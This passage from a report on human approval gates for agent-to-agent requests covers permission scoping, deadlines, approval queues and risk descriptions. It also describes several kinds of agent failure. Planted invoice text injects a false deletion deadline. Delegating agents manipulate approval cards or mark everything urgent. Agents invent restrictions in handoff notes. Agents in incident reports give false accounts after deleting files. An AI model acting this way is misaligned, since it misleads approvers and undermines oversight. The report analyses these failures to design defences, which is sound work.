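These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Training can also help, as Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found with a small open model that performed simulated household and shopping tasks. The training rewarded honest estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time receives an average reward of 0.79 if it states 0.3, but only 0.43 if it states 0.9.

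When Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts, its AUROC rose from roughly chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three test environments. Part of this gain came from detecting how far along an attempt was, and a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output did as well or better in two of the three environments. Some of the ability remained after Hathidara removed that effect, and in tests where the agent acted live, it came mainly from identifying at the first step which tasks would fail. An approver needs that early prediction, though applying the result to a request between two agents is an inference.

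An agent's estimate that it is 94% likely to succeed means little unless the approver can compare it with past results. If, for example, 151 of the last 200 requests that the agent rated above 90% had succeeded, the approver could expect similar requests to fail about a quarter of the time. If no such record exists, the review card is probably better without the percentage.

### Requests that do not name an operation

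The storage agent's card lists "archive-files" and "delete-files" as separate skills, but an A2A request has no field for naming a skill. The approver therefore has to guess from the message's content which one the finance agent wants.

According to AGNTCY, a call to a tool includes the tool's name, unlike a task delegated to an agent. A rule that every deletion needs approval can therefore be applied when the storage agent calls the file store, but by then the agent has already begun the task.

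Under AGNTCY's proposed extension, the sender would declare a skill, as well as actions and resources, in the message's metadata. For the invoices, the skill would be "archive-files", the actions would be "copy" and "delete", and the resources would be the 12,400 files on the list. The storage agent could check the finance agent's declaration when the message arrives, and the approver could compare that commitment with whatever the storage agent later tries to do.

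Since the sender writes the declaration, AGNTCY adds the rule that a declaration may only narrow the sender's existing permissions. Suppose the finance agent may delete invoices but not payroll records, while the storage agent can delete both. If the storage agent treated a declaration as permission, the finance agent could declare "delete payroll records" and have the storage agent delete them. Under AGNTCY's rule, an action may go ahead only if it falls within both the finance agent's existing permissions and its declaration, so the payroll records would stay off limits even if the finance agent declared them. If it declared only the 12,400 invoices, the other 28,600 files would also be off limits for this task, even if it had permission to delete them.

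The storage agent must also compare the declaration with the work it infers from the message, and refuse the task or ask for authorization if the work exceeds what was declared. This comparison still depends on how the agent interprets free text. If the declaration is "copy" but the message contains the instruction "clear out the folder", the agent should stop the task, but a careless agent might miss the conflict.

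Nothing forces the declaration to be narrow, so the finance agent could declare the whole folder. An agent that doesn't support the extension would ignore it, and the review card would then show a limit that nothing enforces. The gate should therefore first confirm that the receiving agent supports the extension. A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required, so the storage agent could require a declaration from every caller.

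The purpose of the task can't limit the agent in the same way. "Free up storage space" helps a person judge whether deleting invoices makes sense, but AGNTCY notes that no server can check a command against a goal written in ordinary prose.

### How authority should shrink along the chain

A declaration covers one handover, but authority usually passes through several. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and describes five layers between a person and the system that finally acts. Each layer should receive no more authority than the layer above it may pass on, and preferably less. The table applies these layers to the invoices.

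| Layer | In the example | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| User | An accounts manager who wants old invoices archived | Copying and deleting 12,400 invoices, out of everything the manager can open |
| Operator | The company that runs the finance agent | The same, except for any originals that record-keeping rules protect |
| Orchestrator | The finance agent | Access to the listed files only, with deletion after copying |
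| Sub-agent | The storage agent | One command for one batch of files |
| Tool endpoint | The file store | Nothing; it carries out the command |

Surapani and colleagues use a different invoice example to show how this goes wrong. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every login check succeeds, but nobody with the authority to approve the payment has done so. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with legitimate access uses that access on behalf of someone who has none.

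Some credentials can prevent this kind of growth. A macaroon, for example, is a credential to which a holder can add conditions. The finance agent could add "only these 12,400 files" and "only for this task" before passing it on. The file store would then check each command against those conditions, if it can interpret them. Surapani and colleagues caution that agreement on how to do this across many agents comes from a few early proposals.

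A review card could show the chain as one line per layer, with the number of files each layer could affect, and highlight any line where the number grows. In the invoice request, the number would grow from 12,400 on the accounts manager's line to 41,000 on the storage agent's. The comparison has to start from what the user asked for, because a rule that only stops agents from passing on more access than they hold would allow the request if the finance agent itself can delete everything in the folder.

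A2A doesn't supply the information for such a display. Lotfi and colleagues found that each agent receives only the identity of its immediate caller, so the storage agent can identify the finance agent but not the accounts manager. AGNTCY's article includes a sample credential that would name the person and each agent acting on that person's behalf, but AGNTCY's identity service doesn't issue such credentials yet. For now, the company itself has to record the chain as each request passes through the gate.

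### Access needed, requested and already held

The approver needs to compare what the agent can do with what it would be allowed to do. For example, the storage agent might already have permission to read the whole folder, because it indexes the files every night, and to write to the archive.

| Access | Needed for the task | Requested | Already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read originals | 12,400 files | 41,000 files | 41,000 files |
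| Write copies to the archive | 12,400 files | Not mentioned | Whole archive |
| Delete originals | 12,400 files, after copying | 41,000 files | None |

The 28,600 unrelated files appear in two rows, one for reading and one for deleting, but the approver's decision affects only the deleting. The storage agent can already read those files and could still do so after a refusal. Somebody should probably question that access separately from this request. Approval would give the agent a new ability to delete the files, which the task doesn't require. An approver who saw only the "requested" column might spend as much effort on the reading as on the deleting, while one who saw only the new access would never learn that the agent could already read suppliers' bank details.

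The figures in the "requested" column come from the request. Those in the "already held" column should come from the file store when the review card opens, because a figure recorded when the company first registered the agent may be out of date. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent's reach can grow without any change to its code, for example when an assistant approved to read a calendar later gains access to email.

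The "needed" column is the hardest to fill in. In this example, software can count the files on the list, but a person still has to know that the list is right. For a request such as "sort out the duplicate suppliers", nobody may know in advance how many records the work will affect. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, a system that derives the necessary permissions from a task's wording, but they warn that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request could produce permissions that are too broad. When nobody can establish what a task needs, the review card should show "unknown" instead of the requested figure, because copying that figure would make any request look proportionate.

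An accurate list of permissions helps approvers only if they read and understand it. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied whether Android users did so. At the time, Android showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. The researchers surveyed 308 people online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Of the people surveyed, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

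Android enforced those permissions, so the list showed what an app could actually access, unlike the skills on an Agent Card. Most people still didn't use it. An employee whose job includes approving requests may read more carefully than someone installing a game, so the figures don't apply directly to approvers. But approvers would probably have some of the same trouble understanding permissions, since a label such as "storage.objects.delete" is no clearer to an accountant than Android's permissions were to phone users. An approver needs no technical knowledge to understand "This would also let the agent delete 28,600 files that the task does not need," and can respond by asking for a narrower request.

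## Deadlines: how much time there is and what happens if nobody answers

An approver who objects to the 28,600 unrelated files can ask for a narrower request only if there is time for the finance agent to write it and for somebody to review it. The invoice request gives only one time limit, which is that the work should be finished by 18:00. Three other time limits affect the decision, so a review card that shows only one of the four can mislead the approver.

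### Four clocks

| Clock | What it measures | Invoice request, received at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Task deadline | When the work must be finished | 18:00 |
| Review expiry | When the gate stops accepting a decision | 17:00 |
| Access lifetime | How long the receiving agent can use the access granted for the task | Until the task closes, or 18:00 at the latest |
| Expected response time | How long the approver usually takes to answer | 20 minutes |

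If the card shows only the task deadline, an approver who reads it at 17:20 will think there are 40 minutes left to decide, even though the job can take 50 minutes and the storage agent could lose its access partway through deleting the files. A card that shows only the review expiry, such as "expires in 5 minutes", makes a task look urgent when the company may just have chosen a short limit. An approver who sees only "Access: 1 hour" can't tell when to decide. If that hour starts at approval and the storage agent is busy, the access may also run out before the job is done. The expected response time helps the finance agent plan, but the approver can't learn from it what happens if they answer late.

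Some technical standards already separate the review expiry from the access lifetime. *OpenID Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication Core 1.0* (Fernandez, 2021) describes how a person can use a phone to authorize a request that began on another device. The authorization request and the resulting access token have separate lifetimes. Both fields are called "expires_in", and both are 120 seconds in the examples, so a programmer could easily put the wrong one on a review card. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, also gives each approval request its own expiry, five minutes in its example.

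A2A leaves these limits to whoever builds the system. The current draft, which AGNTCY quotes, doesn't define how long an authorization stays valid or how to revoke it. In the tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a task can have a lifetime that starts when the server creates it, and the server may discard the task once that lifetime is over. If the lifetime is shorter than the approver's response time, the task could be gone before the approver answers.

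### The latest decision time

The approver needs to know the last moment at which an approval still leaves enough time to finish:

latest decision time = task deadline − cautious running time − margin

For the invoices, 18:00 minus 50 minutes of running time and a 10-minute margin gives 17:00.

The running time should be one that similar jobs rarely exceed, not the average. Suppose half of such jobs take less than 35 minutes, but one in ten takes more than 50. Using 35 minutes would move the latest decision time to 17:15, and at least one in ten jobs approved at that time would finish late. The running time should come from records of earlier jobs, where they exist, because an agent's forecast may be too optimistic. The margin covers delays outside the job itself, such as the gate's final checks. If the storage agent is busy until 17:30, no decision can meet the deadline, and the card should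 show this instead of 17:00.

The card should display the latest decision time most prominently, because the approver has to act by then. It should also show who set the deadline and what happens if it is missed, because an approver who sees only "Due 18:00" can't tell whether the work can wait. A card might read, "Decide by 17:00 to finish by 18:00. Deadline set by the accounts manager. If missed, tonight's import of receipts waits until tomorrow." An approver who reads this can reasonably let the import wait while someone narrows the request. If missing the deadline meant a large penalty, the same approver might call a colleague for help.

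The review should normally expire at the latest decision time. A later expiry would let the approver approve work that has too little time to finish, and a much earlier one would lose hours in which somebody could have answered. If an approver still wants the work at 17:20, they should ask the accounts manager for a new deadline, and the gate should treat the amended request as a new version.

### What to do when nobody answers

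When an approver doesn't answer, the gate can block the work, escalate the request to another person, extend the wait, or let the work proceed. If it blocks the work, the record should show "expired", not "refused". The best response depends mainly on whether someone can undo the task and how much harm a delay would cause.

| | Delay costs little | Delay costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Extend the wait. Example: adding labels to archived invoices | Escalate, then proceed if the company agreed to this in advance. Example: disconnecting a server that is leaking customer data |
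| Hard to undo | Refuse. Example: deleting the invoices | Escalate early, then refuse. Example: paying a supplier on the last day before a penalty |

Refusing is usually the right default, because a company can run most tasks tomorrow but may never recover a deleted file. But refusing is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If nobody answers a request to disconnect the leaking server, a refusal lets the leak continue. The company should decide in advance what the agent may do in such an emergency, because there may be no time to find an approver.

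Escalation has to begin while the approver's deputy still has time to answer. If the review ends at 17:00 and the deputy usually responds within 20 minutes, the gate should notify the deputy by 16:40. Extending the review beyond 17:00 helps only if the person who set the deadline also moves the deadline.

Letting work proceed when nobody answers is hard to reconcile with requiring approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* offers a clearer alternative, a "notify" category for medium-risk actions that go ahead while an operator is kept informed. If a company is willing to let a task go ahead without an answer, it should probably put the task in that category. The log would then record that a person had a chance to object, not that anyone approved the work.

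### What current software does by default

Several agent frameworks wait forever for a person to answer unless a developer sets a limit. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. The A2A client in AG2, another framework, also sets no time limit on human input by default. No work starts without an answer, but a deadline can pass unnoticed, and someone may approve the request weeks later, when its list of files is out of date.

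The framework described in Agno's *Timeout* also has no time limit by default. A developer who adds one can choose whether Agno approves the output, skips the step or cancels the whole workflow when time runs out. Agno recommends cancelling when a step is critical, and approving only when the output is low-risk and delays are harmful. In its first example, an agent drafts an email. If nobody responds within five minutes, the draft counts as approved and another agent sends it. The email is about a team lunch, but a developer could easily reuse the code for more important messages. Agno has no background timer and checks the limit only when other software resumes the workflow, so a countdown on a review card could reach zero and nothing would happen until then.

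Other example systems deny the action if nobody answers. The workflow in Microsoft's tutorial *Approval Workflows* denies a request after 300 seconds without an answer. Developers can choose to allow the action instead, but the tutorial calls this rare, because an unimportant action wouldn't have needed a person's approval. A sample assistant in *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) repeats its question a limited number of times and then denies the action, because "silence is not consent". A denial also applies for the rest of the user's prompt, so the model can't keep asking until someone gives in. The agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels a risky action if the approval times out.

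Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes much longer waits. Its workflows can wait for months or years, and its example of an expense approval allows seven days. A separate example schedules a reminder after 4 hours and escalation to a manager after 24. These intervals may suit expenses, but for an invoice request that arrives at 14:00, the reminder would not come until the 18:00 deadline. Microsoft's five-minute limit is too short, because the request would expire at 14:05 even though the approver could have answered until 17:00. The gate should count back from the latest decision time instead of forward from the request's arrival, as both of these do.

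Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, sets no response time and no rule for what happens if nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit for every approval. If nobody answers in time, it says the system should notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or use a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation.

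### How long requests wait

Even an approver who never leaves the desk may answer too late if requests arrive faster than expected. Suppose that requests arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per hour, and that one approver can review *m* per hour. If *a* is less than *m*, standard queueing theory gives the share of requests still undecided after *t* hours as:

exp(−(*m* − *a*)*t*)

The chance that exactly *n* requests are ahead of a new one is (1 − *a*/*m*)(*a*/*m*)ⁿ, and the new request must then wait for *n* + 1 reviews, including its own. Combining the waiting times for every possible *n* gives the formula. The average time until a decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) hours, so it depends on the approver's spare capacity, *m* − *a*.

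The table shows the results for an approver who takes 40 seconds per request on average, or 90 reviews an hour.

| Requests per hour | Average time until decision | Still undecided after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2 minutes | 2% |
| 60 | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 80 | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 85 | 12 minutes | 66% |

Going from 60 to 80 requests an hour adds a third to the workload but makes a five-minute wait about five times as common. At 90 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

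More careful reviews also leave more requests waiting. If the approver spends 50 seconds per request instead of 40, the share undecided after five minutes at 60 requests an hour rises from 8% to 37%. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer of AI-generated work who weighs the loss from a missed error against the delay that checking causes to other tasks. The more harm that delay does, the riskier work has to look before it is worth checking. A busy queue can therefore lead to shallower reviews even if the reviewer behaves sensibly.

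Adding a second approver can cut waiting times by far more than half. If 80 requests arrive an hour and each approver can review 90 an hour, one approver would leave 43% undecided after five minutes, while two sharing a queue would leave about 0.1%. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, uses this type of queue to connect staffing with the rules that decide which actions need human review. If the expected wait is longer than the time in which an action can be reversed, the company must add staff, send fewer requests for review, or block or deny the action. SARC also requires a system to deny any action that nobody can review within that time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting and slowing or pausing agents when reviewers have too much to do.

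The formula assumes that the approver is always available and handles requests in order, that requests arrive independently of one another, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the average wait before a review began would be half as long. A five-minute expiry would shorten the queue by removing old requests, so fewer than 43% would expire at 80 requests an hour, unless the agents resent the expired ones.

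Agents are especially likely to break the assumption that requests arrive independently, because an orchestrator may split a goal into parts and send them all at once. Suppose an approver receives an average of 40 requests an hour, but they all arrive on the hour. The formula predicts that 2% will be undecided after five minutes, but the approver will have reviewed only seven or eight by then, leaving about 80% undecided. The last request will wait almost 27 minutes. Breaks also cause long backlogs. If 60 requests arrive during a one-hour lunch and new ones keep coming at the same rate, the approver will need two hours to catch up.

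A company should therefore estimate response times from its own records, preferably by hour of the day. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly delays grow as an approver gets busier.

### What time pressure does to decisions

Experiments generally show that people make worse decisions when rushed, even with help from software. The setup closest to approving a request is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds. More information about the reasons for the advice improved accuracy overall, but didn't offset the harm from time pressure.

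In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants answered correctly 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. Most of the difference came from missed targets, which rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0. If time pressure affected approvers the same way, it would mainly lead them to approve more requests they should have refused.

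Time pressure can also make people rely more on software, although the evidence that it makes them accept more wrong advice is weaker. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials when they had 2 seconds to look and 14.8% when they had 10. Some of the extra changes were sensible, because participants' initial answers were worse when they had less time to look.

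When the system was wrong, its advice lowered participants' accuracy by 44% with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. This suggests that time pressure makes bad advice more harmful, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. With its help, participants were right in 78.9% of all trials, well below the system's own accuracy.

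*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it.

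Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that people relied less on automation under time pressure.

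People in these experiments had seconds to make mostly simple visual judgements, while the approver of the invoice request may have three hours. Applying the results to delegated tasks is therefore an inference, and it is most plausible when an approver opens a request shortly before it expires or has many others waiting. Even a clear explanation of the request may not make up for the lack of time then. Showing "Decide by 17:00" is probably also better than showing a ticking countdown, which could create pressure when there is plenty of time. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* concludes that decision support can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only when the advice comes after the person's own assessment, so approvers should perhaps make an initial judgement before seeing any verdict that software recommends.

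### Urgency is a claim

A false deadline can create the same pressure as a real one. The finance agent might have copied 18:00 from the accounts manager's instructions, inferred it from an old schedule, or made it up. An attacker could also have planted it. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain hidden text stating that the company must delete its records by 18:00 today, and the finance agent might repeat this as a requirement.

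In a draft on a related problem, Rosomakho and colleagues have the service that controls the data sign a description of the operation and the reason it needs approval. The software that displays the request must rely on this description and treat anything the agent adds as advisory. The draft doesn't discuss urgency, but the same approach would work for deadlines. The review card could show "18:00, confirmed by the accounts manager" when the gate has checked the deadline, and "18:00, according to the finance agent" when it hasn't.

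The delegating agent also shouldn't control how its deadline affects the order of reviews. If every request marked "urgent" goes to the front of the queue, the finance agent can get faster answers by marking all its requests urgent, while other agents wait longer. AWS warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as a request can't reliably classify the request's risk, because that content could influence the classification. The same is probably true of urgency. A company could use fixed rules, such as giving priority only to deadlines that appear in its own scheduling system.

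In the standard that Fernandez describes, an application may ask for a particular expiry time, but the server decides whether to use it. The gate could treat the finance agent's deadline the same way. The company, rather than the agent, should also decide what happens if nobody answers. Otherwise, an agent could send a request at 02:00, give the approver ten minutes to respond, and start work if no answer comes.

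An unconfirmed deadline may still be real, so an approver shouldn't ignore it. In the invoice example, the approver could quickly call the accounts manager to check whether the files have to be gone by 18:00, and might also learn whether anyone wanted the originals deleted.

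## Risks: describing what could happen and who says so

The approver needs to know what the work could damage. A risk assessment is useful only if it contains facts the approver can act on and whoever wrote it was in a position to know them.

### What a risk description contains

Suppose the review card for the invoice request carries only the label "High risk". The approver knows to be careful, but not how. The same label would fit a payment to an unfamiliar bank account, where it makes sense to phone the supplier, or an email to every customer, where it makes sense to read the draft. For the invoices, the approver should ask for narrower access and find out about backups, but can't work that out from the label. To support a decision, a description has to cover at least the five points in this table.

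| What to describe | The invoice request | What the approver can do |
|---|---|---|
| The effect in the world | The agent copies invoices to an archive, then permanently deletes the originals | Approve the copying and hold back the deletion |
| How many records or people it touches | 12,400 invoices if all goes well, up to 41,000 files if it doesn't | Ask for access to the 12,400 only |
| Whether anyone can undo it, and until when | Copies: at any time. Deleted originals: from a backup, for 30 days | Have someone check the archive within 30 days |
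| What leaves the organisation | Suppliers' prices and bank details go to the vendor that runs the storage agent | Check that the vendor's contract covers such data |
| What is unknown | Whether the nightly backup still includes this folder | Ask the backup administrator before deciding |

The entry on undoing needs particular care, because an "undo" operation may not restore the earlier situation. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. It notices the overspend and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Even a complete reversal may come too late if somebody has already reacted. For example, an auditor who asks for a deleted invoice on Tuesday may record it as missing before the file is restored on Wednesday.

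Information can also leave the organisation, or reach the wrong people inside it, when the request has nothing to do with sharing. In one task in *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a manager asks an agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan. The calendar is visible to the whole company, so an informative title would reveal the employee's performance problems. A description of only the requested action, "creates one calendar event", would omit this risk.

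### Why a command does not reveal its effect

An action's effect can be hard to establish because approval prompts usually show what an agent plans to run and leave the user to work out what will happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports about AI agents and files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused any harm.

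Failures in user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports had both problems. People who lose files are more likely to write a report than people whose agent caused no trouble, so the reports are evidence of how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

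A command's effect depends on what the software it instructs does. Approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains. An ordinary command to build a program can run hidden code from a malicious component, which might read the user's login keys. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's entire home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

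Software that screens commands has the same problem. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual delete command, won't stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found that such filters, which check a command's text but not its effect, were a contributing factor in 52 reports.

The effects of a delegated task are probably even harder to predict than those of a command, because the receiving agent hasn't yet chosen which commands to run. This is an inference, since the reports are about agents acting directly for a user.

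Approvers can sometimes see a task's effects before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. For the invoices, a similar trial run could show the approver which files the storage agent would delete, including any signed contracts that its name pattern had matched by mistake.

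But a trial run can't undo the exposure of a password that an agent has already read, and holding back file changes doesn't stop the agent from sending an email or making a payment. Even damage to files is often permanent. Among cases where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

### Four possible authors

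Someone, or some software, has to turn these facts into a description. The table compares four candidates.

| Author | What it knows | Interest or blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating agent | Why somebody wants the work done | Can't finish its own task without approval; may not know how the receiving agent works |
| Receiving agent | Its own tools and the steps it usually takes | Its provider may earn money from the work; it may overestimate itself |
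| Separate automated checker | The request, and any records the company lets it read | Has no stake in the task, but may not know its purpose and can raise many false alarms |
| Fixed rule | Only the features its author listed, such as "deletes files" | A persuasive message can't sway it, but it ignores everything else about the case |

The finance agent is well placed to write the purpose of the invoice request, but it may miss side effects. Li and colleagues gave four models 110 ordinary requests in simulated workplaces, five times each. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The tasks were harder than everyday work, because the researchers developed them from requests that had led another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to act unsafely in two of three runs. The benchmark measured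 the models' actions rather than their descriptions of risk, but an agent that overlooks a leak while doing the work will probably also leave it out of a risk description.

Agents can also report restrictions that nobody set. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) traced the origins of unsupported rules in agents' handoff notes. Most began as guesses in the agent's earlier reasoning, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval", and became firm restrictions in the notes. A later approver could mistake such a rule for company policy.

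A dishonest delegating agent is a bigger problem. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when the requesting agent wrote the explanation on the approval card than when the approver judged from a description written by trusted software.

The storage agent has more information about how it will do the work, but it may not raise concerns about a request. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically. They argue that current AI systems comply with anything that doesn't trigger a hard safety limit, so a long chain of agents can pass along a harmful request without any of them questioning it. The approver shouldn't treat a lack of objections from the storage agent as a sign that the request is safe.

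Agents are also poor judges of harm they have already done. Zhong and colleagues found that, among the reports that described how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. An agent that can't recognise afterwards that it deleted a file is unlikely to predict the deletion reliably.

Unlike the delegating agent, a separate checker has no interest in a quick approval, but the approver then has to trust the checker. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a confident but wrong summary of a task's consequences could lead reviewers to make the mistakes it is meant to prevent. The paper therefore recommends linking every claim to evidence that reviewers can inspect. It leaves the question of whether reviewers would notice a deliberately wrong summary to a later study.

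Fixed rules are predictable, and an attacker can't change them by hiding instructions in an invoice. But people switch off rules that get in the way of legitimate work. One user in the incident reports turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

No single source can supply the whole description, so the card should probably name the source of each line, as it would for a deadline. The finance agent can supply the purpose, the file store can supply the number of files, and the storage agent can list its planned steps. A fixed rule can mark permanent deletion as irreversible, whatever the agents write.

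### Tool hints: a risk that the provider declares

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a simple format for providers to declare the risks of their own tools. The provider of a server, which offers tools to an agent, can attach four hints to each tool. The client, the application running the agent, can use these hints to decide whether to ask a person first. The definitions and default values below come from MCP's developer reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*.

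| Hint | What "true" means | If the provider leaves it out, assume |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool can delete or overwrite, not only add | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a blog post on the hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a provider could label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. According to the post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust.

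The hints are most useful when a company runs the server itself or has vetted it. With an unknown server, it makes sense to act on warnings but not rely on reassurances, because a false "read-only" hint could lead to lost files, whereas a false "destructive" hint only adds an unnecessary prompt.

Even an accurate hint describes a tool in general, not the specific task. A delete tool has the same hint whether an agent uses it on one temporary file or on 41,000 business records. The danger also depends on what other tools the agent can use, which a hint about one tool can't reveal. The blog post gives the example of a tool that searches emails. If the same agent also reads web pages and can send messages, an attacker could plant an instruction on a page that makes the agent find private emails and send them out.

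Many tools have no informative hint. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. The destructive hint is meaningful only for tools that can change things, and just 12.9% of all tools were in that group and had the hint. Publishers marked only 3.1% as destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every hint. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no hints. Carefully selected samples can make coverage look better. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) compared such samples with servers drawn at random and found that the share of tools without safety hints was 17.3 percentage points higher in the random draw.

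*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that run agents. In 39 of them, the destructive hint made no difference to whether the software asked a person before an ordinary tool call. Of the other two, Codex CLI used the hints to decide, and Qwen Code left the decision to a language model.

### Why "unknown" needs its own value

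An MCP hint can be true, false or missing, so software needs a default for when it is missing. Treating a tool as safe because it has no warning would be a serious mistake. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools in the registry have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 88%.

Treating "unknown" as "dangerous" is safer but leads to more approval requests for harmless tools. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the combinations had no enforced human approval by default. If every application required approval unless a tool's hints marked it as harmless, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools whose hints mark them as harmless. Applications would also request approval for harmless tools in 82.6% of combinations,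 up from 32.5%.

An automated gate that can only stop a task or let it through can reasonably treat "unknown" as "dangerous", but a human approver can also find out more. If the card shows "dangerous" when nobody has checked the backup, the approver may refuse a safe request. Showing "unknown: does the nightly backup include this folder?" instead could let the approver settle the question with a two-minute call.

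Trofimov and Novikov illustrate the risk of guessing with an agent that pays an invoice and gets no confirmation. If the agent assumes that the payment failed and pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If it assumes that the payment succeeded, the supplier may receive nothing. If it asks for a refund to be safe, it may receive money it never paid. The agent needs to check whether the payment went through before doing anything else.

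They also argue that tool interfaces should distinguish established facts from assumptions. The same distinction would help on a review card. "Backup confirmed at 14:05" is an established fact, while "Backup assumed, because the company backs up most folders" is a guess that might be wrong for this folder.

### When most warnings are false

An automated checker can be accurate on most tasks even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose that 1 task in 200 is harmful, and the checker flags 90% of harmful tasks and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 tasks, the results would be roughly as follows.

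| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 flagged tasks are harmful, or about 8%. Harmless tasks are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful tasks that the checker flags, and *f* the share of harmless tasks that it flags, the share of flagged tasks that are harmful is:

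*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The 1 in 200 figure is an assumption, and a company would have to estimate its own. The checker's error rates are realistic, since they almost match those of GPT-5.5 when it screened Agent Cards in the study described earlier. With the error rates of Claude Haiku 4.5, which raised far more false alarms in that study, only about 1% of flagged tasks would be harmful.

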